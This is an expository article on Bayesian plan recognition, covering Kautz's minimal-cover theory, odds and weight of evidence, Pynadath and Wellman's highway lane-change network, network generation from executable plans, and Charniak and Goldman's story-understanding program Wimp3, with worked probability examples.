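# Bayesian plan recognition: inferring an agent's plan and next action from what it is seen to do

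## What plan recognition is and why it calls for probabilities

Plan recognition means working out an agent's plan after seeing only part of its behaviour. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology took up the problem in the 1970s, and have since worked on it for understanding stories and conversations, for software that helps its users, for games against an opponent and for traffic. The Bayesian approach treats plan recognition as a probability problem. The observer starts with a model of how an agent comes to adopt a plan and how the plan leads to action, then reasons backwards from the observed behaviour to the plans that could have caused it.

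A driver in the middle lane of a three-lane highway sees the car behind move into the right-hand lane. That car may be starting to overtake on the right, preparing to exit, or just moving to the slower lane. Pynadath and Wellman (1995), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, built a recogniser for such scenes and mention several uses for an inferred plan. It helps an observer predict behaviour, such as whether the car will cut back in ahead, and interpret behaviour already seen, since a move into the slow lane means something different if it begins an overtaking manoeuvre. It also helps an observer influence the plan, for instance by moving over so that the other driver need not pass on the right. Goldman, Geib and Miller (1999), in *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, had in mind a more cooperative use, in which a program recognises what an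 industrial operator is trying to do in a crisis and then carries out some of the steps itself.

### Terms

A *world state* is the situation at one moment, here the lane and speed of each car. An *action* turns one state into another. A *goal* is a condition that the agent wants the world to meet, such as being off the highway by a certain exit. In the simplest case, a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that meets the goal. *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2019) defines a plan for the goal $G$ from an initial state $s_0$ as a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$ such that the agent can perform each $a_i$ in state $s_{i-1}$, producing $s_i$, and the final state $s_n$ satisfies $G$.

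Most plans have more structure than a list. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a space-station operator who, to cut power consumption, must open an access panel and then shut off two experiments in either order. Cutting consumption is in turn one of two ways to achieve a larger aim, making more power available. The word "plan" therefore has to cover any structured course of action an agent has adopted to serve its goals, from a single lane change to a hierarchy of subplans.

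The *recogniser* is the person or program that observes the agent and infers its plan. Freedman and Zilberstein describe the recogniser's problem as a triple of background knowledge, a sequence of observations, and a set of hypotheses to match against the observations. The background knowledge is often a *plan library*, which lists the plans an agent might follow, with each plan's steps and any constraints on their order.

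The set of hypotheses depends on what the recogniser is meant to infer. *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial by Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026), separates three tasks that have all been called plan recognition. Plan recognition proper infers a whole structure, including the tasks the agent has finished and those still to come. Goal recognition infers only a label for what the agent is trying to achieve. Activity recognition attaches labels such as "changing lanes" or "braking" to stretches of noisy sensor data. A recogniser can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, it may infer with near certainty that a driver wants the next exit but be unable to predict whether the driver will first overtake the lorry ahead.

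It also matters whether the agent wants the recogniser to understand. In *keyhole recognition* the agent acts without regard to its observer, like someone seen through a keyhole. In *intended recognition* the agent arranges its actions to make its intentions clear. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) credits both terms to 1981 work by Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. Their *Beyond question answering* (1982) argues that a question-answering system should work out the plan behind a user's question and then plan a helpful reply. A driver on the highway is mostly a keyhole case, but one who switches on the turn signal is, at that moment, trying to be understood.

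Mirsky and colleagues add the adversarial case, in which the agent is hostile to recognition. An observer should interpret the same action differently in each setting. When a cooperative agent does something ambiguous, that is evidence against any plan the agent could easily have made clearer. A hostile agent may do something obvious as a feint. A keyhole observer can ignore both complications, and most of the field has built its methods for this setting, according to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017).

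### Covering the observations with the fewest plans

Most early programs dealt with one domain at a time. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed a general theory based on logic, which Goldman and colleagues thought in 1999 had framed the discussion ever since. In Kautz and Allen's theory, the recogniser has a library that lists top-level plans, which agents carry out for their own sake, and the actions that belong to each. It looks for the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for, or *covers*, every observed action.

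Kautz's later exposition gives an example with a library of four top-level plans. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to the bank. Hiking requires only going to the woods, and cashing a cheque only going to the bank. If the recogniser sees someone get a gun, it cannot deduce anything about the person's plan by logic alone, because the library includes the rule that hunters get guns but not the rule that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so every observed action must be part of some plan in it. The recogniser can then conclude that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

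Next the person goes to the bank. The two actions could belong to a single robbery, or to a hunting trip and a cashed cheque. Kautz also assumes that the observations belong to as few top-level plans as possible, so the recogniser concludes that this is a robbery. If other information rules out a robbery, it infers two plans instead, hunting and cashing a cheque.

The theory's conclusions all follow by ordinary deduction from explicit assumptions, and when several minimal covers remain, the recogniser can still assert whatever they have in common. But hunting and robbery each cover the first observation with one plan, so the theory can conclude only "one or the other", although almost anybody would say hunting. Pynadath and Wellman illustrate the problem with a story from Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, in which Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He may be taking a trip or planning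 to bomb a plane. Each explanation needs one plan, so counting plans gives no reason to favour the trip.

The second step of the gun example is arguably worse than a tie, because the minimal cover is the robbery, even though people who own a gun and have business at the bank must vastly outnumber bank robbers. Kautz was aware of this limitation, and said that a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can represent some plans as more likely than others from the start. His reservation was practical. A logical language can describe infinitely many plans (this shop or that one, today or tomorrow), and in 1991 nobody had a good way of assigning probabilities to them, whereas in his own theory the recogniser deduces such details.

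Kautz also described a difficulty for any recogniser that looks for a plan that logically entails the observations. Suppose someone walks to the A&P supermarket on Franklin Street. A plan to buy food at a supermarket does not entail going to that particular one, or walking there. The recogniser has to add assumptions until the plan entails the observation, with no principled way to decide which assumptions to prefer. A probabilistic treatment mostly avoids this problem, because a plan need only make the observation more or less probable.

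### Bayes' rule as odds

Let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be two hypotheses about the agent's plan and $e$ the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence as $P(H \mid e) = P(e \mid H)\,P(H) / P(e)$. Dividing the equation for $H_1$ by the one for $H_2$ removes $P(e)$, which is usually the hardest quantity to estimate:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

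The last fraction holds the *priors*, the probabilities of the plans before the evidence. The middle fraction compares the *likelihoods*, how probable the evidence would be under each plan. The left side holds the *posteriors*, the probabilities after the evidence.

As an invented example, suppose that on a given day one adult in a hundred in a rural district goes hunting and one in a million robs a bank. The prior odds are 10,000 to 1 in favour of hunting. Both plans include getting a gun, so seeing someone get one is equally probable under either plan. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 10,000 to 1. Kautz's theory ties the two plans because only the priors separate them, and its covering rule doesn't use priors.

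Now the person goes to the bank. A robber is certain to go there, while perhaps one hunter in twenty has an errand there the same day. The likelihood ratio is therefore 20:1 in favour of robbery, which reduces the odds in favour of hunting from 10,000:1 to 500:1. The visit is good evidence of a robbery, but robbery remains very improbable. Bayesian inference can also favour explanations with fewer plans. If every plan had a prior of one in a hundred and agents adopted plans independently, a particular pair of plans would have a prior of one in ten thousand. A single plan that explained the evidence equally well would be a hundred times as probable as the pair. Goldman and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference favours the minimal explanation when plans are equally likely, but can depart from it when they are not.

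Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the *weight of evidence*. In base 10, the log odds of hunting over robbery start at 4. The gun adds nothing and the visit to the bank subtracts 1.3, which leaves 2.7. Alshehri and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, use the weight of evidence to explain to people why a program has inferred one goal rather than another. They assume equal priors, which makes the weight of evidence equal to the logarithm of the posterior odds. This is convenient for explanation, but in the gun example it would leave out the prior odds, which are the only reason to believe in the hunting trip, and the visit to the bank would put robbery ahead by 20 to 1.

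### Bayesian networks

Odds are enough for two hypotheses and a couple of observations, but a lane change depends on the driver's goal, the surrounding cars and the driver's habits. Listing a separate probability for every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because $n$ yes-or-no variables require $2^n - 1$ numbers. A *Bayesian network* reduces the count by recording which variables directly affect which. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it. Every node has a *conditional probability table*, with one distribution for each combination of its parents' values; a node without parents has a prior.

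Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, uses a household to explain Bayesian networks. When the family is out, the outdoor light is more likely to be on and the dog is more likely to be in the yard. Bowel trouble also sends the dog to the yard, where someone may hear it bark. Describing these five variables takes 31 probabilities without the network and ten with it. A network twice the size would need 21 instead of 1,023.

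The saving comes from *conditional independence*. Barking is evidence about whether the family is out, but only because it is evidence about whether the dog is out. Once an observer knows whether the dog is out, learning that the family is out does not change the probability of hearing a bark. In general, given its parents, each variable is independent of all other variables except its direct and indirect effects. The probability of any complete assignment of values to the variables is then the product of one entry from each table.

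The family's absence and the dog's bowel trouble can each explain why the dog is in the yard. The two are independent until someone sees the dog there, after which evidence about one changes the probability of the other. With Charniak's figures, seeing the dog puts the probability of bowel trouble at about 2.5 per cent. Learning that the family is at home raises it to 3.2 per cent, because that rules out the more likely explanation. Learning that the family is away lowers it to 1.1 per cent. Likewise, when two possible goals could each explain an agent's action, evidence for one makes the other less likely.

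The highway needs only a chain of three nodes to show the method at work: goal → plan → action. Let the car behind have one of two goals, to leave at the next exit (prior 0.2) or to get ahead of the traffic (0.8). The remaining tables, again with invented numbers, are these:

| Plan | Probability if the goal is the exit | Probability if the goal is to get ahead | Chance that the car moves right under this plan |
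|---|---|---|---|
| Shift one lane right and stay there | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Overtake | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Keep to the middle lane | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

Before the car does anything, the probability of a shift to the right is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.22. The same calculation gives 0.41 for overtaking and 0.37 for keeping to the lane.

Then the car moves right. Multiplying each plan's probability by the chance of that move under the plan gives 0.22 × 0.90 = 0.198 for the shift, 0.41 × 0.20 = 0.082 for overtaking, and zero for keeping to the lane. These add up to 0.28, the overall probability of the move. Dividing by 0.28 gives posteriors of 0.71 for the shift and 0.29 for overtaking. Overtaking was the most likely plan before the move, but it is now less than half as likely as the shift.

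Inferring the goal takes one more step. A driver who wants the exit moves right with probability 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.64, and a driver who wants to get ahead does so with probability 0.19. The likelihood ratio is about 3.4 and the prior odds were 1 to 4, so the posterior probability that the driver wants the exit is 0.46. The recogniser can therefore be fairly confident of the plan while remaining almost evenly split on the goal. A driver in front who only wants to know whether the car will come back into the middle lane does not need to infer the goal.

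These figures also illustrate conditional independence. If the recogniser learned that the plan was to overtake, the probability of the exit goal would be 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2 per cent. Seeing the car move right would not change that probability, because the action provides information about the goal only through the plan.

### What sets plans apart from other patterns

The same arithmetic applies when the hidden cause is not a plan, such as a dog's bowel trouble. Pynadath and Wellman identify two features that set plans apart. The first is that plans are structured linguistic objects. Researchers write them in languages ranging from simple sequences of actions to full programming languages, and a recogniser can use the grammar. In the highway model, for example, overtaking consists of two lane changes in opposite directions, so a recogniser that has seen the first can predict the second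 if the driver is overtaking. As far as this feature is concerned, plan recognition is a kind of pattern recognition, and any general technique for finding patterns will work.

The other feature is that a rational agent constructed the plan from its beliefs, preferences and knowledge of what it can do. Pynadath and Wellman use this feature to distinguish plan recognition from pattern recognition. It means that evidence about what the agent believes or wants is evidence about the plan, even before the agent has acted. For example, a fast driver stuck behind a slow car will probably overtake if the left lane is clear. Rationality also gives a recogniser some basis for the entries in the middle columns of the table above, which would otherwise be guesses. How much it narrows them depends on the theory of rationality. If drivers always chose the best available plan, most of the entries would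 be close to 0 or 1. The more a theory allows for haste, habit and error, the less an observer can infer about the plan from a driver's situation.

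## Laying out the network: situation, mental state, plan, action and effect

A chain that runs from goal to plan to action leaves out the agent's situation. A driver who wants to get ahead will overtake if a lorry is in the way but stay in lane if the road is clear, so the probability of overtaking given the goal is an average over traffic conditions, many of which the recogniser can see. Pynadath and Wellman argue that a recogniser should use these conditions. Their framework runs from the state of the world in which the agent plans to the agent's mental state, then to its plan, its actions and their effects on the world.

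### The general framework

The *initial world state*, $w_0$, is the state of the world when the agent starts planning. The recogniser sees only part of it, called the *context*, $c$. The agent forms a *mental state*, $m$, made up of its beliefs, preferences and knowledge of its own capabilities. The beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, and the preferences may be simple goals or degrees of utility. If Jack, who packed a bag and went to the airport, belongs to a terrorist group, all three parts of his mental state may differ from an ordinary traveller's. He may know a lot about airport security, want publicity for the group and be able to conceal a bomb.

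A rational planning procedure takes the mental state and chooses the plan, $\pi$, that best satisfies the agent's preferences given its beliefs and capabilities. The plan produces activity, $a$, which changes the world to $w_1$. The recogniser may see the activity directly, but often sees only some of its effects, $o$. The state of the world before the activity is evidence of which plan would have made sense to the agent, and the state afterwards is evidence of which plan the agent carried out.

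As a Bayesian network, the framework breaks the joint probability of all these quantities into seven factors:

$$P(w_0, c, m, \pi, a, w_1, o) = P(w_0)\,P(c \mid w_0)\,P(m \mid w_0)\,P(\pi \mid m)\,P(a \mid \pi)\,P(w_1 \mid w_0, a)\,P(o \mid w_1)$$

Each factor leaves out some of the earlier variables, and each omission is an assumption.

The factor $P(w_0)$ is not conditioned on anything, because Pynadath and Wellman define the initial world as causally prior to everything the agent does. This isn't quite true of a driver, whose present lane is partly the result of earlier plans. The driver may have moved into the right-hand lane because their exit was coming up. With no arrow from the intended exit to the lane, the lane alone provides no evidence about the exit. Pynadath and Wellman have a similar problem with speed, since a driver's current speed is evidence of the speed the driver wants.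 They suggest putting whatever the recogniser has already learned into the prior.

The plan depends directly on $m$ but not on $w_0$, so the world affects the plan only through the agent's beliefs. Jack's plan is not affected by an important diplomat on an outgoing flight if he doesn't know the diplomat is there, but it is affected if he wrongly believes that one is on board. On the highway, a motorcycle in a driver's blind spot doesn't discourage a lane change, so a recogniser that detects the motorcycle should not conclude that the driver will stay in lane.

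The most restrictive of these assumptions is that activity depends only on the plan, which Pynadath and Wellman call "a sufficient specification of activity". Two drivers with the same plan must then have the same probability of taking each action, even if one is more impatient. If impatient drivers cut in more sharply, the modeller has to make "overtake and cut in" a separate plan. The assumption also rules out a driver who starts to overtake and then gives up because the traffic has changed, unless the plan already includes that possibility. Pynadath and Wellman (2000), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, relaxed the assumption for the same highway by having the driver check the traffic at every step, wait until a lane change is safe and possibly abandon it.

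Finally, the later world depends on the earlier world and the action, but not directly on the plan. A move to the right puts the car in the right-hand lane whether the driver is leaving or overtaking. This assumption is easier to accept than the one about activity because it is mostly about physics.

A recogniser can work with fewer blocks. Goldman and colleagues let the situation influence which goals an agent adopts, so their space-station operator is more likely to want extra power when a spacewalk is coming up. But they don't otherwise represent the state of the world, so the operator's actions have no effects in their model. That works if the recogniser observes the actions themselves, but on the highway it observes only their effects, which are where the cars end up.

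### The highway network

To apply the framework, the modeller replaces each block with a small network of its own. Pynadath and Wellman's version describes one observed car over two steps of driving:

| Block | Variable | Possible values | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Lane | Left, middle, right, off the highway | None |
| Context | Distance along the highway | Positions | None |
| Context | Speed | Speeds | Lane |
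| Context | Eight clearances: front, back, left, right and the four diagonals | Clear or not | None |
| Preferences | Intended exit | Exits further on | None |
| Preferences | Target speed | Speeds around the limit | None |
| Beliefs | At the exit? | Yes or no | Distance, intended exit |
| Beliefs | At target speed? | Too slow, too fast, right | Speed, target speed |
| Plan | General manoeuvre | Keep lane, shift one or two lanes either way, overtake | Lane, both beliefs, six clearances |
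| Plan | Passing direction | Left, right, neither | General manoeuvre, clearances beside and diagonally ahead |
| Plan | Acceleration | Speed up, slow down, hold speed | At target speed? |
| Communication | Turn signal at each step | Left, right, off | General manoeuvre, passing direction; at the second step, also the first signal |
| Activity | Sideways move at each step | Left, right, stay | General manoeuvre, passing direction |
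| Activity | Change of speed at each step | Up, down, none | Acceleration |
| Effects | Lane and speed after each step | As in the context | Previous lane or speed, and the action |

In the running example, the observer drives in the middle lane and watches the driver of the car behind. The observer's car makes that driver's "front" clearance false. A car to the observer's left would occupy that driver's front-left diagonal.

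Pynadath and Wellman place every possible exit further along the road than every possible position. Drivers don't head for exits they have already passed, but here no position rules out an exit, so the network needs no arrow between the two. The network also has no nodes for capabilities. Pynadath and Wellman assume that every driver knows all the manoeuvres and how well each would serve in the current traffic.

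The driver's two beliefs are always correct in this model. The car's position and the intended exit determine whether the driver is at that exit, and the actual and target speeds determine whether the driver is going too slowly. The belief nodes summarise these variables, which keeps the general manoeuvre's table smaller. If there are four possible lanes, two answers about the exit, three about speed and 64 patterns of six clearances, the table needs 1,536 rows, one for each combination. Without the belief nodes, distance, intended exit, speed and target speed would feed the manoeuvre directly and, with ten values each, increase the table to 2.56 million rows.

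Here is one of the 1,536 rows, with invented numbers. The driver is in the middle lane, going slower than desired and not yet near the exit. A car is directly in front, and the other five relevant spaces are empty.

| Keep lane | One lane left | One lane right | Overtake | Two-lane shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0 |

A two-lane shift from the middle lane would take the car off the highway, which makes no sense away from the exit. If the driver were already at the target speed, most of the 0.73 probability would move to keeping the lane. Pynadath and Wellman expect one manoeuvre to be clearly preferable in most situations. They based part of their model of the driver's choices on a project to build an automated taxi.

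The passing direction has its own table. With both sides free, a driver who has decided to overtake might go left with probability 0.95. With a car on the front-left diagonal, the probabilities might be 0.05 for going left, 0.55 for going right and 0.40 for waiting (again invented). A car beside the observer therefore helps explain why the car behind moved right. In Pynadath and Wellman's example, its presence is enough to make overtaking the most probable plan.

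The model has no arrow between the acceleration and the general manoeuvre, although the two are correlated on real roads. For instance, a driver who is moving right is more likely to be slowing down than one who is overtaking. In the network, this correlation comes from a common cause, the driver's judgement of the current speed. A driver who is going faster than desired has a reason both to slow down and to move right. Once that judgement is known, the manoeuvre provides no further information about the acceleration.

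Every manoeuvre produces two sideways moves. A one-lane shift to the right is "right, stay", and overtaking on the right is normally "right, left". Both start with a move to the right, so after the first observation only their prior probabilities and the context distinguish them. The second observation helps to separate them, but not perfectly, because an overtaking driver who finds the way blocked has to stay in the right-hand lane for a while.

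The recogniser observes the car's lane after each move, not the move itself. The previous lane and the move completely determine the new lane. Pynadath and Wellman work out how the clearances to surrounding traffic would change (after a move to the left, a car that was ahead on the left is now probably straight ahead), but they leave them out of the later observations for simplicity. So if a gap opens in the middle lane just after the car has moved right, the network can't use it to predict whether the car will come back.

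### Choices left to the modeller

The modeller can delete the belief node for any part of the world that the agent perceives perfectly, because the agent's belief about that part always matches the fact. Likewise, a recogniser with perfect sensors needs only one node for both what is there and what it observes. The highway network assumes that both the agent and the recogniser have perfect sensors. *Decision-Theoretic Reasoning for Traffic Monitoring and Vehicle Control* (Wellman and Russell, 1995) describes this network alongside a companion model that keeps separate sensor nodes, because a vehicle's readings of its surroundings are incomplete and noisy.

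An imperfect belief can also go without a node if the modeller averages over it. For a belief $b$ and a goal $g$, the table for the plan becomes

$$P(\pi \mid w_0, g) = \sum_b P(b \mid w_0)\,P(\pi \mid b, g)$$

Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers miss the sign for their exit. Drivers who have seen it start to overtake just before the exit 1 per cent of the time, and those who have missed it do so 40 per cent of the time. Averaged over both groups, the probability of overtaking is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 3 per cent. Pynadath and Wellman's 2000 model averages in this way. It gives drivers at their exit a small probability of overtaking, to allow for those who haven't noticed the exit, and has no node for whether they have noticed.

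The shortcut fails if the driver makes several decisions while holding the same belief. With the averaged figure, the probability that a driver starts to overtake on two separate occasions before the exit is 0.03², or about 0.0009. But a driver who missed the sign is unaware of it on both occasions, so the correct figure is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.40², or about 0.008, nine times as high. For this reason, Pynadath and Wellman's 2000 paper keeps explicit variables for lasting features of the driver, namely preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness.

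At the other extreme, a recogniser that can observe nothing about the initial world or the agent's mind can omit the situation and mental-state blocks. Summing over them leaves a single prior for each top-level plan, which is what Charniak and Goldman used for understanding stories. This loses no information, because the recogniser had no evidence to enter in the omitted nodes.

Otherwise, the modeller must judge how much of the mind to include. *Bayesian network approach to building an affective module* (2026) covers the mental states that affect driving, such as mental load, but leaves their influence on driving actions as an extension. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) answers questions about what characters in a story believe or want, and uses a program to choose the mental variables. The program adds a variable only if it makes the answer certain enough to justify the larger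 model.

A modeller can give every plan in a hierarchy its own yes-or-no node, with arrows from general plans to more specific ones. When subplans exclude each other, a single node with several values is tidier, and the highway network uses one for the passing direction. In both cases, the table must give a subplan zero probability when its parent plan is absent, because a driver who is not overtaking, for example, cannot be overtaking on the left.

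If a trustworthy agent announces its plan, the recogniser can set the plan variable to the announced value. The highway network as Wellman and Russell describe it has no signal node, so it can handle a turn signal only in this way, which means treating every signal as true. Pynadath and Wellman's 1995 version treats the signal as uncertain evidence instead. Its signal nodes depend on the manoeuvre, and their probability tables allow for drivers who forget to signal or signal wrongly. An arrow from the first signal to the second represents habit, since a driver who didn't signal when pulling out to overtake probably won't signal when coming back.

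The arrow between the two signals is a compromise. A habit belongs to the driver rather than the plan, so by the framework's logic it should have a node in the mental state, but with only two signals the arrow has the same effect. The 2000 model treats signalling as one of the driver's actions, partly because under its rules a high-level plan can affect the state of the car only through an action.

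### Generating a network from executable plans

Pynadath and Wellman drew the highway network by hand. A year earlier, *The Automated Mapping of Plans for Plan Recognition* (Huber, Durfee and Wellman, 1994) showed how to generate such a network automatically when the observer already has the agent's plans in executable form. The method was meant for teams of robots or soldiers, since agents with the same design or training can use their own plans as models of each other.

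The plans come from the Procedural Reasoning System, a general-purpose planner. Each plan has a purpose, a context in which it applies and a body that lists the steps. Huber and colleagues use a reconnaissance task in which one agent moves forward while its partner watches from cover. The purpose of the plan "perform bound" is to complete one such advance. In one version, the context is a nearby enemy, and the steps are to move to the next point on the route and then find cover.

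The program starts with a node for the goal, which can be inactive, active or achieved. It then works through the plan, adding nodes and arrows by fixed rules:

| Feature of the plan | What the program adds to the network |
|---|---|
| Step or subgoal | A node that is a child of the goal it serves; the program expands a subgoal by the same rules |
| Sequence of steps | An arrow from each step to the next, besides the arrow from the goal to each step |
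| Context condition | A node that is a child of the goal |
| OR branch (one alternative is enough) | A chain of steps for each alternative, with inhibitory arrows between their first steps |
| AND branch (all parts are necessary) | The same chains without the inhibitory arrows |
| Competing goals | A node for each goal, with inhibitory arrows between them |

An *inhibitory* arrow is an ordinary arrow whose table makes one node less probable when the other is true. For instance, a partner looking for foliage to hide in is probably not also looking for a rock to hide behind. When several plans serve the same purpose, the program adds an abstract goal above them, such as "deal with the enemy" above "hide" and "attack". It can also attach an evidence node to each step, because it is easier to see someone enter a wood than to know that they did so to hide.

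In one of Huber and colleagues' examples, the partner turns away from the route and goes into some bushes. The network gives a probability of 0.97 that the partner is hiding or has finished hiding, and 0.64 that it has detected an enemy the observer had not seen. The observer can then help its partner.

The method lets the same knowledge be used for both planning and recognition, and the modeller doesn't have to draw the network's arrows. But Huber and colleagues' rules did not yet cover loops or plans with variables, and an executable plan contains no probabilities, so those have to come from another source. The method also represents much less of the agent's mental state than the highway network does. A plan in this format includes the conditions under which it applies, but no target speed or other graded preference to explain why an agent would choose it over another plan that also applies.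 The method also needs plans in executable form, which highway drivers don't provide.

### Which way the context arrow should point

In the highway network, arrows run from the context through the driver's beliefs to the plan, but in Huber and colleagues' networks they run from the goal to the context. An arrow in a Bayesian network only has to represent a probability correctly, so it can run from goal to context even though hiding does not bring an enemy into the area. Huber and colleagues treat everything below the goal as evidence for or against it. If a plan applies only when an enemy is near, an active plan implies that one is near, just as it implies certain steps. Running the arrows this way also keeps the probability tables small. Each context node needs only one distribution for each state of the goal, whereas a goal with ten yes-or-no conditions as its parents would need 1,024 distributions.

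With one goal and one condition, the direction of the arrow between them makes no difference. Suppose the partner hides on one occasion in five, always because an enemy is near, and an enemy is near on one in ten of the other occasions. An enemy is then near with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Reversing the arrow replaces the original tables with $P(\text{enemy}) = 0.28$, $P(\text{hide} \mid \text{enemy}) = 0.2/0.28 \approx 0.71$ and $P(\text{hide} \mid \text{no enemy}) = 0$. Every combination of hiding and enemy has the same probability as before.

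Chickering (1995), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, proved exactly when this is possible. Two network structures are *equivalent* if they can represent the same set of probability distributions. Reversing a single arrow from $x$ to $y$ gives an equivalent structure if and only if the arrow is *covered*, which means that $y$ has the same parents as $x$, plus $x$ itself. In the example above, the goal has no parents and the context's only parent is the goal, so the arrow is covered.

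The guarantee no longer holds when there is a second context condition. If a goal has arrows to both conditions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, reversing the first arrow is harmless and gives $c_1 \to$ goal $\to c_2$. But the goal now has a parent, $c_1$, that is not a parent of $c_2$, so the second arrow is no longer covered. Reversing it anyway would make the two conditions independent causes of the goal. In the original network they were effects of the goal, and were correlated until the recogniser learned what the goal was.

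The direction of the arrows matters when the effect of one fact about the situation depends on another. If the sides are free, a slow car ahead might raise the odds that a driver starts to overtake from 1:19 to 3:1, a factor of 57. If there are cars on both sides, it might barely raise them, since the driver has nowhere to go. A network with both facts as parents of the manoeuvre can represent any such pattern in the manoeuvre's probability table. If the arrows instead run from the manoeuvre to each fact separately, the slow car multiplies the odds by $P(\text{slow car} \mid \text{overtake}) / P(\text{slow car} \mid \text{no overtaking})$, which is the same whether or not the sides are free.

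Pynadath and Wellman say that Huber and colleagues could reverse the links because their context variables had no predecessors or internal structure, and that this would not be possible for an agent with more complex, interacting preferences. Chickering's condition is stricter because it also applies to the goal's parents. Huber and colleagues' rules place "hide" below the abstract goal "deal with the enemy", which is not a parent of the enemy sighting. Reversing only the arrow from "hide" to the sighting would make sighting an enemy independent of wanting to deal with one when the recogniser didn't know whether the partner was hiding. To follow the causal order, the modeller would also have to draw an arrow from the sighting to the abstract goal.

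Recent driving models often keep the arrow from intention to observation because it is convenient for learning from data. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) infers whether another driver means to yield or pass by multiplying separate probabilities for each observed quantity given the intention, so it has the limit just described. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, start with the same eight neighbouring positions as the 1995 network, but drop the two directly alongside from most of their models because these did little to separate the intentions. They use "intention" to mean something narrower than a plan, only that a lane change to the left, one to the right or neither will occur within the next few seconds.

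Kılınç and colleagues avoid the separate factors by fitting one joint distribution to the car's motion and surroundings for each intention. In a second version, they train a classifier to estimate $P(\text{intention} \mid \text{observations})$ and divide by $P(\text{intention})$. By Bayes' rule, the result is proportional to the likelihood of the observations, so in effect they reverse the arrow after training. For a single moment, with all the observations in one node, Chickering's condition holds, so the arrow can point either way.

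It stops being harmless once the model links successive moments. Each intention then has the previous intention as a parent, and the observations do not. Kılınç and colleagues assume that the chance of moving from one intention to another doesn't depend on the traffic, though they expect this and their other independence assumption to hold only approximately. In their model, a lorry pulling out ahead therefore changes the odds of a lane change by the same factor whether or not the driver already intended to change lanes. In the 1995 network, the lorry would be a cause of the decision.

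## Setting prior probabilities and revising them with context

Besides its arrows, a network needs probabilities, starting with the probability of each plan before the agent has acted. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman, who worked on programs that understand stories, made the main case for including these priors. In their account, the recogniser first constructs the plans that could explain the observed actions, then chooses among them. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991), they use facts about the world and a set of rules to construct a Bayesian network, then look for the most probable plans in it.

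In their example, Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. These actions are equally likely whether he plans to take a trip or bomb a plane, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds, as they did for the hunter and the robber who each got a gun. If people make ten million air trips for every plan to bomb a plane (an invented figure), the odds stay at ten million to 1 in favour of the trip. The actions rule out plans that never involve an airport, but they can't change the odds between the trip and the bombing.

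Pynadath and Wellman point out that the bombing becomes more plausible if the recogniser knows that Jack belongs to a terrorist organisation. Suppose half of all bombers belong to a known group, compared with one traveller in a million. Membership then has a likelihood ratio of 500,000 in favour of a bombing, which reduces the odds in favour of the trip to 20 to 1. The trip is still the better explanation because, on these figures, even members of such groups mostly go to airports to travel. A recogniser could also start from priors for members of terrorist groups, which would give 20 to 1 directly. Using those priors and then applying the likelihood ratio would count Jack's membership twice and put the bombing ahead by 25,000 to 1.

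### How Wimp3 finds candidate plans

Kautz objected to priors because there are infinitely many possible plans to assign them to. Wimp3, Charniak and Goldman's story-understanding program, never has to list them all. The network for a story is infinite in theory, but the program builds only the part that the text has made relevant. *Dynamic Construction of Belief Networks* (Goldman and Charniak, 1990) describes the method.

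Wimp3 reads text one word at a time. For each word, a parser produces statements about the word and its grammatical relations to the other words. Rules use these statements to add nodes and arrows to the network. The program then recalculates the probabilities in the part of the network that the new nodes could affect. It rejects hypotheses that have become too improbable, and the remaining hypotheses can trigger further rules.

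In the sentence "Jack went to the liquor-store", the word "liquor-store" leads the program to add a node for a liquor store. The program keeps that hypothesis, so it adds a plan to buy liquor there. "Went" can also mean "died", but the grammar of the sentence rules out that meaning, so the program never builds explanations for Jack's death.

The rules let the program reason from an observation to its possible causes, while the arrows run from cause to observation. When the program reads an ambiguous word, it adds a node for each possible meaning and draws an arrow from each meaning to the word, because the writer's meaning caused the choice of word. Likewise, it reasons from an action to a plan that would explain it, but draws the arrow from the plan to the action.

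A single clue may fit many plans, so the program also needs a quick way to search its library. Carroll and Charniak (1991), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Marker-Passing Techniques for Plan-Recognition*, treat the library as a graph whose nodes are kinds of plan, action and object, and whose links join plans to their parts and general kinds to specific ones. When the program reads about a supermarket in a story, it marks that node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours. When it reads that someone went somewhere, it does the same from "going". If the two sets of marks meet at "supermarket shopping", the path between the clues is a candidate explanation, namely that the person went to the supermarket to shop.

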